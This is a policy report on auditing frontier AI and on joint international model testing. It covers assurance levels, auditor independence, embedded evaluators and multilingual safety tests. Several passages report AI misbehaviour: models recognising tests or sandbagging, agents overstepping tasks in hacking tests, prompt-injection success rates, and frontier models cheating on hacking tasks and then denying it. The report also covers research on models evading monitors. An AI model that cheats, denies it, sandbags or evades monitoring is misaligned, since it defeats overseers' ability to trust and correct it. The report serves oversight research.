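Brundage and colleagues propose assurance levels that link the conclusions an auditor may draw to the access and time the auditor had. They acknowledge that their cost estimates are rough.

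| Level | Time and access | What an auditor might conclude | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months. The auditor questions several versions of a model and reads some internal documents. | Standard tests turned up no sign of a particular dangerous ability. | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months or longer. The auditor also sees parts of the model's internals, samples of logs and decision records, and interviews staff. | The company ran the tests it described and followed its own release procedure. | $1 million or more |
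| 3, high | Several years. The auditor can examine any model, process or decision, with continuous monitoring. | The company carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size. | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous. Several independent teams use tamper-evident records and make surprise visits. | The company kept to an agreed restriction, even allowing for attempts to cheat. | Several million dollars a year |

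Auditors at the lower two levels can find mistakes and negligence but will probably miss deliberate fraud. In January 2026 the proposal recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Under its timeline, level 3 would "possibly" be reached in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, but only if significant investment began soon.

A company can also refuse to give the auditor access to something. Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditor draw an adverse inference when the company gives no adequate reason, just as financial auditors qualify their opinion when a client withholds evidence. Otherwise, a company with a serious problem would do better to refuse access than to grant it. A company with a good reason, such as a security risk, could let the auditor examine the material in restricted rooms or on restricted devices. Later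 sections describe more elaborate methods for protecting secrets.

National audit offices have a statutory right to the records of the agencies they audit, which no private auditor can match. That right often doesn't extend to the agencies' suppliers, particularly foreign ones. If an agency buys fraud-detection software without an audit clause in the contract, its auditors may be unable to examine it. A developer or deployer using HUDERIA can carry out the assessment with its own staff, who can see everything, but no outsider has to check their conclusions.

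An ISO certifier reads documents, interviews staff and samples records to see whether they match the organisation's procedures, and can award a certificate without running the model. For health tools, the WHO and ITU group instead wanted assessors to test the software on data kept secret from developers. A developer that has seen the test X-rays can train its software on them, and the score will then be no guide to how the software performs on new patients.

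### Testing for bias with enough records

A hypothetical example illustrates the effect of access. A benefits-fraud model wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants in group A and 6% in group B. The agency's auditor doesn't know these rates and has to estimate them from a sample.

Chance alone will produce some difference between two samples. The standard error measures how large that difference typically is. With *n* honest claimants from each group, and true rates of *a* and *b*, it is:

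standard error = √( *a*(1 − *a*)/*n* + *b*(1 − *b*)/*n* )

For 500 people per group, this gives a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98/500 + 0.06 × 0.94/500), or about 1.2 percentage points. The four-point gap is about 3.2 times as large. For 100 people per group, the standard error is about 2.8 points, and the gap is about 1.4 times as large. Auditors and scientists conventionally treat a difference of about two standard errors or more as unlikely to be chance.

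| Honest claimants per group | Flags the auditor would expect | Gap in standard errors | Chance of detecting the gap | Range for B's rate compared with A's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 in A, 30 in B | 3.2 | About 90% | 1.5 to 6 times |
| 100 | 2 in A, 6 in B | 1.4 | About 30% | 0.6 to 15 times |

The last column shows the 95% margin of error if the auditor finds exactly the expected number of flags. With 500 per group, even the bottom of the range is above the limit of 1.25, so the agency has clearly broken the rule. With 100 per group, the same threefold gap is compatible with group B being treated better than group A. The approximations are rough for such small counts, but a more exact method would not make the smaller audit conclusive.

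An agency could therefore get a favourable audit without falsifying anything, by giving the auditor 200 files instead of 1,000. About seven times in ten, the auditor would truthfully report that the difference was not statistically significant.

The auditor needs to choose the files as well as receive more of them. If group B makes up 3% of honest claimants, a random sample of 1,000 honest claimants would contain only about 30 of its members, and the auditor would need nearly 17,000 to reach 500. Drawing 500 directly from group B takes far fewer files, but requires the full register and a record of who belongs to which group. The auditor must also know which claimants were honest, which requires the investigations of unflagged claims described earlier. A right to "reasonable access" might cover none of this. An international standard should specify a minimum sample for each group and the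 auditor's right to draw it.

Access to the software itself lets auditors test how individual characteristics affect its output. In 2023 journalists at Lighthouse Reports and *Wired* published an examination of software that Rotterdam had used to rank welfare recipients for fraud investigations. The city had given them the code and the trained model, and had accidentally included training data. They could change one characteristic of a claimant at a time and see how the score changed. Being a woman, being a parent or speaking poor Dutch raised it. The journalists could not have found this through correspondence with the city alone. A higher score isn't the same as a wrongful flag, so an auditor would still want the outcomes of real investigations.

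Frontier models are harder to test, because a model might recognise the test or deliberately underperform. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors choose their own measures, record the questions and the criteria for success before they see results, and rerun some of the company's tests. The company would promise not to look at the auditor's questions or train on them. These precautions work better against a company that presents its model flatteringly than against a model that hides its abilities. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are also evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

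### Reporting the conclusion

Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to state the scope, everything the auditor left out and why, the assurance level, the conclusions and the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. Unless the report lists what was left out, a reader can't tell whether the auditor examined a risk and dismissed it or the company refused to discuss it.

In the benefits case, "we found no evidence of bias" would be a poor conclusion for the smaller sample. A useful report would add that, with group A's rate at 2%, the test could reliably detect a problem only if group B's rate was about 14% or higher. Readers could then see that the audit had hardly tested for bias. The calculation takes one line, and a standard could require auditors to include it.

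Auditing methods differ in who sees the results. Public audit offices normally publish their reports and present them to parliament. An ISO certifier gives detailed findings to the client, and outsiders usually see only the certificate. A HUDERIA assessment ends with a plan for reducing harms, which the organisation may keep private unless national law requires disclosure. For frontier companies, Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the board and sometimes to regulators, and publishing a summary that the auditor certifies as fair.

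A foreign hospital would get only the summary under this arrangement. That may be enough to choose between two suppliers, but the hospital's regulator would need more to investigate a death. Regulators could exchange full reports in confidence, as medicines agencies already do with some inspection findings. This would fail between the governments that trust each other least, but most hospitals don't buy from suppliers in rival states.

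### Following up

Once the auditor in the benefits case has found the gap, the agency could lower the number of flags, change the data the model uses or withdraw the software. If it keeps the software, someone should repeat the test on the corrected system with a fresh sample, because the agency could adjust its model until the original 1,000 files looked fair.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate normally lasts three years, with a lighter check each year. If a developer updates its model monthly, the product may change a dozen times between checks. The certificate covers how the developer manages those changes, not the product itself, but many buyers will not realise this.

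Brundage and colleagues propose that how often something is checked should depend on how quickly it changes. Auditors would review a company's safety culture and decision-making once or twice a year, and again after a major release or serious incident. Software would continuously monitor the model's behavior for changes. Each certificate would name the version and settings it is based on, and would lapse or be downgraded if these changed materially. There is no agreed definition yet of a material change. A rule triggered by minor changes would leave every company permanently uncertified, and auditors would come under pressure to ignore it.

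Public auditors usually rely on publicity and parliamentary questions to get their recommendations implemented. If an agency does nothing, they can report that a year later, which embarrasses the minister but does not repay a claimant. When an organisation refuses to act, an audit needs the backing of some other authority, and none of the international methods provides one.

### The American auditor commitments

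The United States is about to test outside auditing on most of its leading developers at once. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for all AI.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies agreed to four layers of control over frontier models. Internal controls would monitor a model's abilities and behaviour in training and use. An internal team would check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator would also assess them. An independent board committee would receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company fixes the problems. The agreement created no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and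 said AI companies should police themselves.

According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), the companies have since accepted dates. Each is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting. There is no deadline for the auditors to complete any work.

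Oddly, the companies will hire auditors a month before they have to settle the standards for the controls being audited. An auditor hired early could help make those standards stricter, but it would then be judging partly its own work. A company could also hire an auditor under a narrow contract and then define the controls to fit that contract.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, identifies a larger gap in the Accord, which doesn't define who is qualified to be an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells accredited AI audits and would profit from a rule requiring accreditation, but the omission is plain from the Accord's terms.

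Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and chair of the White House AI task force, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to Daws (2026) in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*. American stockbrokers have long had such a body, but a government regulator can overrule it. Without such a regulator, the companies that need auditing would in effect choose the criteria.

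### What the auditors can see

Anthropic and OpenAI had begun admitting outside evaluators before the White House set its deadline. In September, both companies' chief executives promised these evaluators employee-like access. The terms of three arrangements show how widely such access can vary.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, working in Anthropic's offices | Six people for four months | A team that OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
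| Access | Internal tools, on company equipment | Training, evaluations and internal use, within set limits | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected alignment tests, and records of past runs |
| Publication | METR publishes its results, but Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings | Public reports, with a right to explain the conditions and limits of the work | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

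The METR terms come from Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internals, alongside the two assessors in the table.

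Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan to study whether models try to subvert the methods that developers use to align or control them or their successors. The team will examine whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind it. Four months inside the company is long enough to learn something about each of these questions, and this is close to the moderate assurance level.

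*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the nonprofit Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If they disagree, Transluce can go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

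The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. Transluce can examine at least one such model, and outsiders otherwise learn least about these models. If Transluce found that the model had tried to deceive its testers, OpenAI's board committee would know but foreign governments would not.

Employees are another source of evidence. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, which could discourage employees from reporting problems. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to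 speak to other staff, that embedded assessment has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks people should be glad that OpenAI voluntarily chose credible assessors but should recognize that it has not done what Altman promised. OpenAI presents the pilots as fulfilling the Accord, which he finds plausible. If the pilots do fulfill it, the Accord is a much weaker commitment than the September pledge, because six weeks with selected tests would satisfy it. A company could also truthfully announce on 31 December that it had hired its auditor.

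### Are the auditors independent?

METR has attracted the most criticism. Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, lacks independence and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that such ties could disqualify an auditor in accountancy.

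The argument about authority is hard to answer, because a bank supervisor can stay when the bank objects, while METR needs the developer's permission. The argument about social ties is weaker evidence of what METR will do. In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models, and NPR reports that it caused concern in the field and led to calls for regulation. An evaluator that only wanted to protect its friends would be unlikely to have chosen that subject. But Anthropic has itself warned about the same trend, so the assessment doesn't show how METR would handle a finding that Anthropic wanted to hide.

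Other critics distrust the evaluators for the opposite reason. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports attacks on some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has long funded work on AI risk. Someone who became an evaluator out of fear of AI may interpret an ambiguous result as dangerous, while someone who hopes for a job at the company may interpret it as safe. Requiring auditors to have no opinion about AI would leave very few candidates, so it makes more sense to publish the methods and have people with different views repeat the important tests.

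Commercial ties are easier to identify. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, yet Accenture announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring its Claude models to corporate clients. Accenture would therefore have trouble qualifying as a strict third party. Goodfire took investment from Anthropic in 2025 and will now assess Anthropic's main rival. Neither tie proves that a report will be dishonest, and the pool of experts is small, but each firm should disclose its tie on the first page of any report it produces.

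### When the company pays

The oldest objection to private auditing is that an auditor who displeases the client may lose the client. Good experimental evidence supports this objection. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India, where each plant chose and paid its own pollution auditor. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

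For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accuracy. These auditors became 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants then cut their pollution.

AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and an outside body could assign the auditors. The second measurement would be harder to arrange. An inspector can put another probe in a chimney, but a second team repeating a frontier audit would need the same access and the same version of the model. A second auditor of the benefits-fraud software could redraw the sample with little effort, so the Indian system would transfer more easily to ordinary systems than to frontier developers.

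Brundage and colleagues also want to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from one client. Other professions use limits of 10% or 15%. An audit firm that served only the six signatories of the Accord, and served them equally, would exceed these limits because it would get about 17% of its income from each. They accept that the limit may have to be higher, or that audit firms will need clients outside frontier AI. They would also bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit and keep auditing separate from consulting.

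Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies equipment and workspace. This removes one source of pressure on the auditor, but a donor-funded nonprofit can't audit every developer each year for free, and it still depends on the company for its next invitation. Auditors may also fear being sued by a company over a critical report. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, with limits so that someone remains liable for the harm.

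### Weak standards and audits as publicity

New York City requires audits of some hiring tools, but its criteria are weak. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools there have had to get an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Employers judge for themselves whether their tools do this, and they have a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply. The law also sets no limit on the bias that an audit may reveal, so an employer that publishes bad results faces no automatic consequence for them.

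A favourable audit can mislead even if the auditor did careful work. In January 2021 the hiring-software company HireVue announced that an independent audit had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. Alex Engler, then at the Brookings Institution, pointed out that the audit covered only one use of the software, a set of ready-made tests for people early in their careers. Readers of the announcement could easily have thought the finding applied to the whole product.

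An audit contract can prevent much of this. It can require the company to publish the auditor's summary alongside any claim about the audit, and let the auditor correct the company in public. Apollo Research secured some of this protection by negotiating the right to explain the limits of its work. Desai adds that auditors themselves should face independent quality reviews.

David Manheim and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that publishing more auditing standards is insufficient and can do harm, because inconsistent standards multiply, people ignore them, and companies can choose whichever suits them. They want a permanent board that develops audit methods and revises them as AI changes, and whose remit includes the development process and the views of affected people. The fields they use as examples include accounting, aviation, nuclear energy and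 pharmaceuticals, where institutions maintain standards instead of issuing them once.

Brundage and colleagues support a similar body, modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American public companies. It would accredit auditors, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. The American board's record supports the case for oversight, but also shows that oversight doesn't guarantee good audits. In its 2023 inspections, the board found that 46% of the audits it reviewed lacked enough evidence for the auditor's opinion. Inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so this figure overstates the rate across all audits. However, the audits were mostly done by established firms applying mature rules to financial accounts, a far more familiar subject than AI.

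A board could also be slow, or come under the control of the industry whose experts it needs. The Manheim proposal makes a persuasive case for constant revision but is less convincing about how a board would keep up with models that change monthly. A sensible compromise would keep the auditor's rights fixed, such as choosing the sample and publishing the limits, and let the board update the tests.

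Brundage and colleagues suggest that, for international use, several governments should be able to appoint and remove the board's members. The board could build on the bodies that accredit ISO certifiers, which already recognise one another's decisions across many countries and have rules for AI in ISO/IEC 42006. If governments wrote stricter requirements on sampling and independence, these bodies could apply them. Governments could also refuse to buy AI for hospitals or defence without an audit at a stated level. This needs no treaty and would give even countries without a frontier developer some influence over the terms.

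## Testing models jointly across countries

Many audit conclusions depend on model tests, but competent laboratories can get different scores for the same model. In autumn 2024, government institutes in the United States and Singapore gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same school maths problems. The American institute scored it at 96.4% and the Singaporean one at 89.9%. A regulator in a third country who saw both scores could not have told that the gap came from the testers rather than the model.

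### The Network and its work

Both institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member, so Washington and Beijing would need another channel for the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expected.

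The Network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, and CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* also describes a shift in its mandate towards the science of measurement. Britain is coordinating the Network in 2026. The American institute is part of the standards agency NIST, which said in February that the institute would continue to advocate for US interests and rigorous measurement in the Network (NIST, 2026).

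Members of the Network (NAAIMES) met in Seoul in July 2026 as they completed their first guide to good practice, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guide, *Best Practice* (2026), is for outside evaluators who run automatically graded tests. It leaves out tests of agents, attempts to break safeguards, and trials of how much a model helps novices. A government worried about July's escape or about biological weapons would want those tests. Members plan to focus particularly on agents next.

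### How a joint test works

The second exercise, which members ran in the months up to February 2025, shows the usual steps. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes it.

1. **Agree on the risk and the tasks.** The institutes chose five kinds of harm, including privacy violations and violent crime, and took about 700 English prompts from existing collections.
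2. **Translate.** They produced more than 6,000 new translations, some by machine, and native speakers checked them.
3. **Fix the settings.** Singapore experimented with the randomness of the models' answers, the limits on their length and the instructions for grading them.
4. **Run the test.** Singapore ran all ten languages. Japan and Australia ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests separately, to see whether a different computing set-up changed the results.
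5. **Grade and compare.** An AI model graded every answer, and people fluent in each language then graded them too.
6. **Publish.** The report gives the scores, the disagreements and the limits of the method.

The Network's guide also recommends that testers register their experiments in advance, as medical researchers do, and approve a draft report before they receive the model.

### What the exercises found

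| Exercise | Models | Tasks | Who ran the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Public benchmarks in maths, reading and multilingual knowledge (14 languages) | United States, Britain and Singapore |
| Second exercise, early 2025 | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Singapore, with separate runs by Japan and Australia |
| Third exercise, 2025: fraud and data leaks | Two unnamed models acting as agents | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
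| Third exercise, 2025: hacking | Two unnamed open models | 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each | Britain, the EU and Australia |
| Singapore and South Korea, 2026 | Three agents | 12 routine tasks involving sensitive data | Both institutes |

The pilot gives the clearest figures on agreement between sites. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reports that the three teams shared their code and logs to find out why their maths scores differed. The causes were the software that extracted the final answer from the model's text and the limit on how long the model could reason. After the teams fixed these, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%, close to the American figure and Britain's 94.8%.

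The teams deliberately wrote different prompts for the reading test. Britain scored the model at 73.3, Singapore at 77.5 and the United States at 82.7. The American team had given more prescriptive instructions, asked the model to reason step by step and spent longer improving its prompts. All three scores were valid, but they measured the same model with different amounts of help. A treaty that set a threshold of 80 would need to specify how much help testers should give the model.

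In the second exercise, people judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but some gaps were large. Japan's institute tested prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions that override the model's rules. These attacks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English.

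The same exercise shows why the choice of grader matters. Japanese graders found 81 unacceptable answers among 400 from one model, and the AI judge caught only 41 of them. Although the judge agreed with the human graders on 90% of the answers, it would have reported a harm rate of about 10% when the human figure was 20%. For the other model, it caught only 11 of 30 unacceptable answers. The human graders could see the AI's verdicts as they worked, so the real disagreement may be larger.

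Grades can also depend on local law. Canada's institute pointed out that for Cantonese speakers in Canada, where T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired, one prompt about copying his poetry was no longer a request to break the law.

### Tests of agents

The Network published the third exercise in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). This exercise moved from testing models' answers to testing agents' actions. Agents received simulated tools for jobs such as sending emails or moving money. Some tasks were plainly criminal, some had malicious instructions hidden in a file, and some were innocent but easy to get wrong, such as posting a batch of tweets when one contained a password.

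The agents did badly, with average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*). Disagreement between people and the AI judges ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language. The tasks and models had changed since the second exercise, so the scores from the two exercises aren't directly comparable.

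The differences between languages are less certain than they look. One model passed 57% of tasks in English and 47% in Farsi. With 156 tasks in each language and a single run, the 95% margin of error on that 10-point gap is about 11 points if the two sets of results are treated as separate samples. A low rate of harm can also reflect incompetence. Canada's reviewers found that agents often began a harmful task in Farsi but couldn't use the translated tools well enough to finish it. The reviewers expect the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

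For the hacking tests, three institutes gave agents puzzles in which they had to find a hidden piece of text, then varied one setting at a time. Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million per attempt barely increased successes. More randomness worsened one of the two models' results and hardly affected the other's. The choice of benchmark mattered most, which makes it hard to measure hacking ability with a single score.

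The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) later tested agents on more realistic tasks, such as setting up accounts for a new employee, with no attacker involved. They looked for five kinds of data leak, including those where an agent failed to distinguish internal from external recipients. None of the three agents was fully correct and safe across all the scenarios. TinyFish's *Agents that complete the task can still leak* summarises a version with 11 scenarios, which each institute ran ten times per model. By Singapore's count, the weakest model had no run that was both fully correct and fully safe. An office that checked only whether agents completed their tasks would have missed many of these failures.

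### What a test result can support

A model that completes a dangerous task under controlled conditions has the capability, but one that fails may lack it or may have been tested with a poor prompt, too few attempts or broken equipment.

Chance alone makes a clean result weaker than it appears. Suppose a model succeeds in a share *s* of attempts. The chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is:

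(1 − *s*)ⁿ

Ten failures in a row are compatible with a success rate *s* as high as 26%, since at that rate all ten attempts would fail about 5% of the time. A hundred failures lower this limit to about 3%, but an attacker who made a hundred attempts at that rate would still have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. In the third exercise, one model solved 39 of 79 puzzles on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did the same on 45.

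The testers' equipment can fail too. A keyword search found signs of faults, such as missing files or services that didn't respond, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. A wrong file name in one puzzle caused four of ten attempts to fail. A more capable model might have worked around these problems, but the scores probably understate what the two models could do.

**Elicitation** means getting a model to perform at the level the test is meant to measure, for example by improving the prompt. As a starting point, NAAIMES suggests that testers look closely at two to five questions, use 70–80% to adjust their method, and keep 20–30% unseen for the final score. Adjusting the method on the final questions is one of the most common serious mistakes, because testers may end up with prompts that work only on those questions.

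The guide says that testers should always grade answers in the same way, but may need different prompts to get the best from different models. Identical prompts work well for checking whether a model has changed since last month. But if a law sets a capability threshold, identical prompts could be unfair, because a prompt that happens to suit one company's model could decide which company has to comply.

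Test settings cause similar disputes. In August, Xinhua reported on British hacking tests of seven models. In ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that clearly went beyond the task, some directed at real people and organisations. The testers had allowed internet access and turned off some safeguards to see the most the models could do. Anthropic and OpenAI replied that these were not the conditions of ordinary use. That is true, and it limits what the test can show about how often customers would see such behaviour, but the test still shows that the models could behave this way. The British institute found no actual harm, but a test that reaches the open internet could cause an incident in another country.

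**Contamination**, when a model has trained on the test questions, is less likely if the questions stay private, but joint testing encourages sharing them. The second exercise's prompts are public, so any country can repeat the exercise, but any developer can also train on the prompts. Canada's institute recommends openness about methods, with exceptions for material such as hacking data. A practical compromise would be to publish a sample of the questions and keep the rest for the institutes, which would have to trust one another to protect them.

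Models can also cheat during the test. When Britain's institute tested five frontier models on hacking tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). Testers should therefore check high scores as well as low ones. They should keep complete logs and read a sample of them, because an average score doesn't show whether a model solved the problem or found the answer elsewhere.

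### Models that recognise a test

Some models that recognise a test say so in their written reasoning, and NAAIMES tells evaluators to report this. But the guide warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and nobody yet has a good way to measure how often that happens.

The problem appears to be growing. OpenAI's November 2026 system card for GPT-6.2 Astra recorded more signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that other methods can't yet fully replace that reasoning as evidence. Evaluators are therefore losing some of the written evidence that helps them notice when a model has recognised a test.

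A model can behave worse in a test than in use, although people usually worry about the reverse. In the third exercise, an agent created a fake identity and used it to submit an application, while remarking that one should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if it had believed the application was real. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven English cases in which agents seemed aware of the simulation, and some of these had no obvious connection to unrealistic tools.

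More realistic tasks would help, as would comparing test results with records from actual use. Repeating the test in another country would not help much if both institutes used the same prompts and tools. A model that recognised the test in London would probably recognise it in Seoul, and both institutes would get the same wrong result.

### Who gets access, and who can use it

The joint exercises have mostly used models with published weights, so all the institutes can be sure they are testing the same version. But because the weights are already public, the results come too late to stop a release. Anyone can also try to strip the safeguards from such a model, so a good score with the safeguards in place gives little assurance to a government worried about misuse.

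Testing a model before release leaves time to change it, but normally requires the developer's consent. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August the White House completed a voluntary framework for testing how well advanced American models can hack. Other governments would learn only what Washington or the developer chose to share. Access is even harder to get for models that a company uses only internally, and OpenAI's agreement with Transluce shows that even evaluators who get access may have to keep the results private.

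AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that more than 100 people signed in September, asks companies to admit several independent organisations and let them disclose their methods, findings and terms of access. Disclosing the terms would be especially useful abroad, because a foreign regulator could see what the testers had been unable to examine. But access doesn't guarantee a useful result, as Brookings notes in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026).

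Most countries could do little with access if they had it. The hacking tests allowed up to 2.5 million tokens for each of 1,190 attempts, or almost 3 billion tokens per model for one set of settings, and only three members ran them. Kenya's institute wrote ten fraud tasks and their tools, checked the Kiswahili results and helped to analyse the hacking data. This division of work is sensible because Singapore can rent more chips but can't easily hire experts in Kenyan fraud. Fluent reviewers are scarce even in rich countries, and in the second exercise one person graded all the Telugu answers.

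France's institute advises institutes with little money to decide first which result would change somebody's decision, then start with a light test and go further only if they find something. For example, a health ministry choosing between two systems for sorting referral letters doesn't need to measure their hacking ability.

### Should countries accept one another's results?

The Network hasn't adopted mutual recognition, under which a test by one country's institute would count in the others. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement, including clear objectives, repeatable methods and attention to different languages. None commits a member to accept another's findings, and participants couldn't agree on how flexible a standard report template should be.

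The case for countries recognizing each other's test results is mainly practical. If a developer updated its model every month and ten institutes each wanted to test it, the developer would face 120 tests a year. Most institutes would get little time with the model, and more people would handle dangerous test material. Recognition would let one well-equipped institute do the work properly. It would also give countries without an institute better evidence than a company's own system card.

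The pilot is a good argument against countries simply accepting each other's test results. If Britain and the United States had accepted Singapore's 89.9%, nobody would have found the error. The Japanese results are another, since a regulator in Tokyo who relied on the English test would have greatly underestimated one model's weakness to prompt injection. An institute may also hesitate to publish bad news about its own country's companies, and developers could take their models to whichever institute was most lenient.

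Countries could get much of the benefit of joint testing by accepting one another's test results, as they do for chemicals. Since 1981, OECD countries have accepted one another's chemical safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and good laboratory practice. Inspectors check the laboratories, so governments don't have to take the quality of the work on trust. Each government still decides for itself whether to allow the chemical.

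AI institutes could likewise share measurements and still make their own decisions. A country would accept another's result only if its own experts could see the logs, and the result would lapse if the model changed materially, as an audit certificate would. The shared evaluation repository planned under the Paris Declaration, which a later section covers, might hold these records. Accepting another country's results is most reasonable for abilities that depend little on language, such as hacking. Each country would still need to test safeguards in its own languages and under its own laws.

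Members would also have to keep repeating some of one another's tests, preferably with different prompts and tools. This would reduce the work saved by sharing tests, but otherwise all ten institutes could be relying on one laboratory's mistake. The Network's members could begin such an arrangement now. Extending it to China would be much harder, because neither China nor the United States is likely to share its logs with the other, and each would suspect the other's institute of protecting domestic developers.

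## Checking how computing power is used

Compute verification uses physical evidence and usage records to find out what a state's or developer's AI chips have been used for. In principle, a verifier can do much of this without reading the model, the training data or the code, which makes it attractive to rivals. Governments that will not show each other their test logs may still be willing to let each other count their chips.

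### Why verifiers start with chips

The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives five technical reasons for starting with compute. Frontier AI needs a great deal of it, and chips can be detected, withheld from users and counted, and are concentrated among a few actors. All five reasons hold for the largest training runs but weaken as the runs get smaller.

According to the board's figures, the compute used to train frontier models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. But whoever reaches an ability first needs the most compute. Better algorithms then let others reach it with fewer chips, which is one reason compute is an imperfect trigger for rules.

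Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellite images reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough to power roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Smaller sites are much harder to identify because they can use the same cooling equipment as hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.

A government can withhold chips, whereas it can't take back a published algorithm. This also makes chips contested. Some countries already control exports of advanced chips, and a government subject to those controls might suspect that a verification scheme was another one in disguise.

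An agreement that limits computing operations must specify the number format, because an "operation" is not a fixed unit. Nvidia's A100 chip, for example, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit ones. Without a specified format, two honest operators could report very different totals for similar work.

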